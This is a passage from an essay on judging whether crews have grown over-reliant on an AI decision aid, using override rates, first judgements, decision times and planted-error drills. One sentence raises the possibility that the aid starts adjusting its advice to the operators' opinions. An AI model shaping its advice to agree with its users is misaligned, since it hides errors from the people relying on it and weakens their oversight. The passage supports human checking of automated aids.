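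First judgements give an earlier signal. If the aid has improved and the crew hasn't changed, the crew's first judgements will conflict with its advice less often. If the crew is checking less, conflicts will be about as common as before, but operators will more often abandon their own judgement and follow the aid. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, similarly treats it as a possible sign of growing over-reliance when people become less likely to keep a correct first answer against wrong advice. Conflicts can also become rarer because the aid has started adjusting to the operators' opinions, in which case neither the aid nor the crew has improved.

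Decision times can help too, because a crew that is still checking should take longer over confusing tracks than over obvious ones. If it now approves both in four seconds, it may have stopped checking. Faster decisions alone don't prove this. Practice also makes people faster, and a quieter period with easier tracks would lower both decision times and the override rate.

Sometimes both explanations are true. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Crews may therefore stop checking an aid as it improves, and miss the rare errors that remain. When the override rate falls, the force should run a short simulator drill with planted errors. If crews catch as many as they did in the acceptance test, the fall is probably good news. If they catch fewer, the force should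 restore the checking before relying on the aid's better average performance, perhaps by asking operators for first judgements again or by moving them between automated and manual work.

How commanders use the log will affect what goes into it. If operators have to justify every override but never an approval, following the aid becomes safer for their careers. Reviewers should ask the same questions about a sample of approvals and not treat a low override rate as a target.
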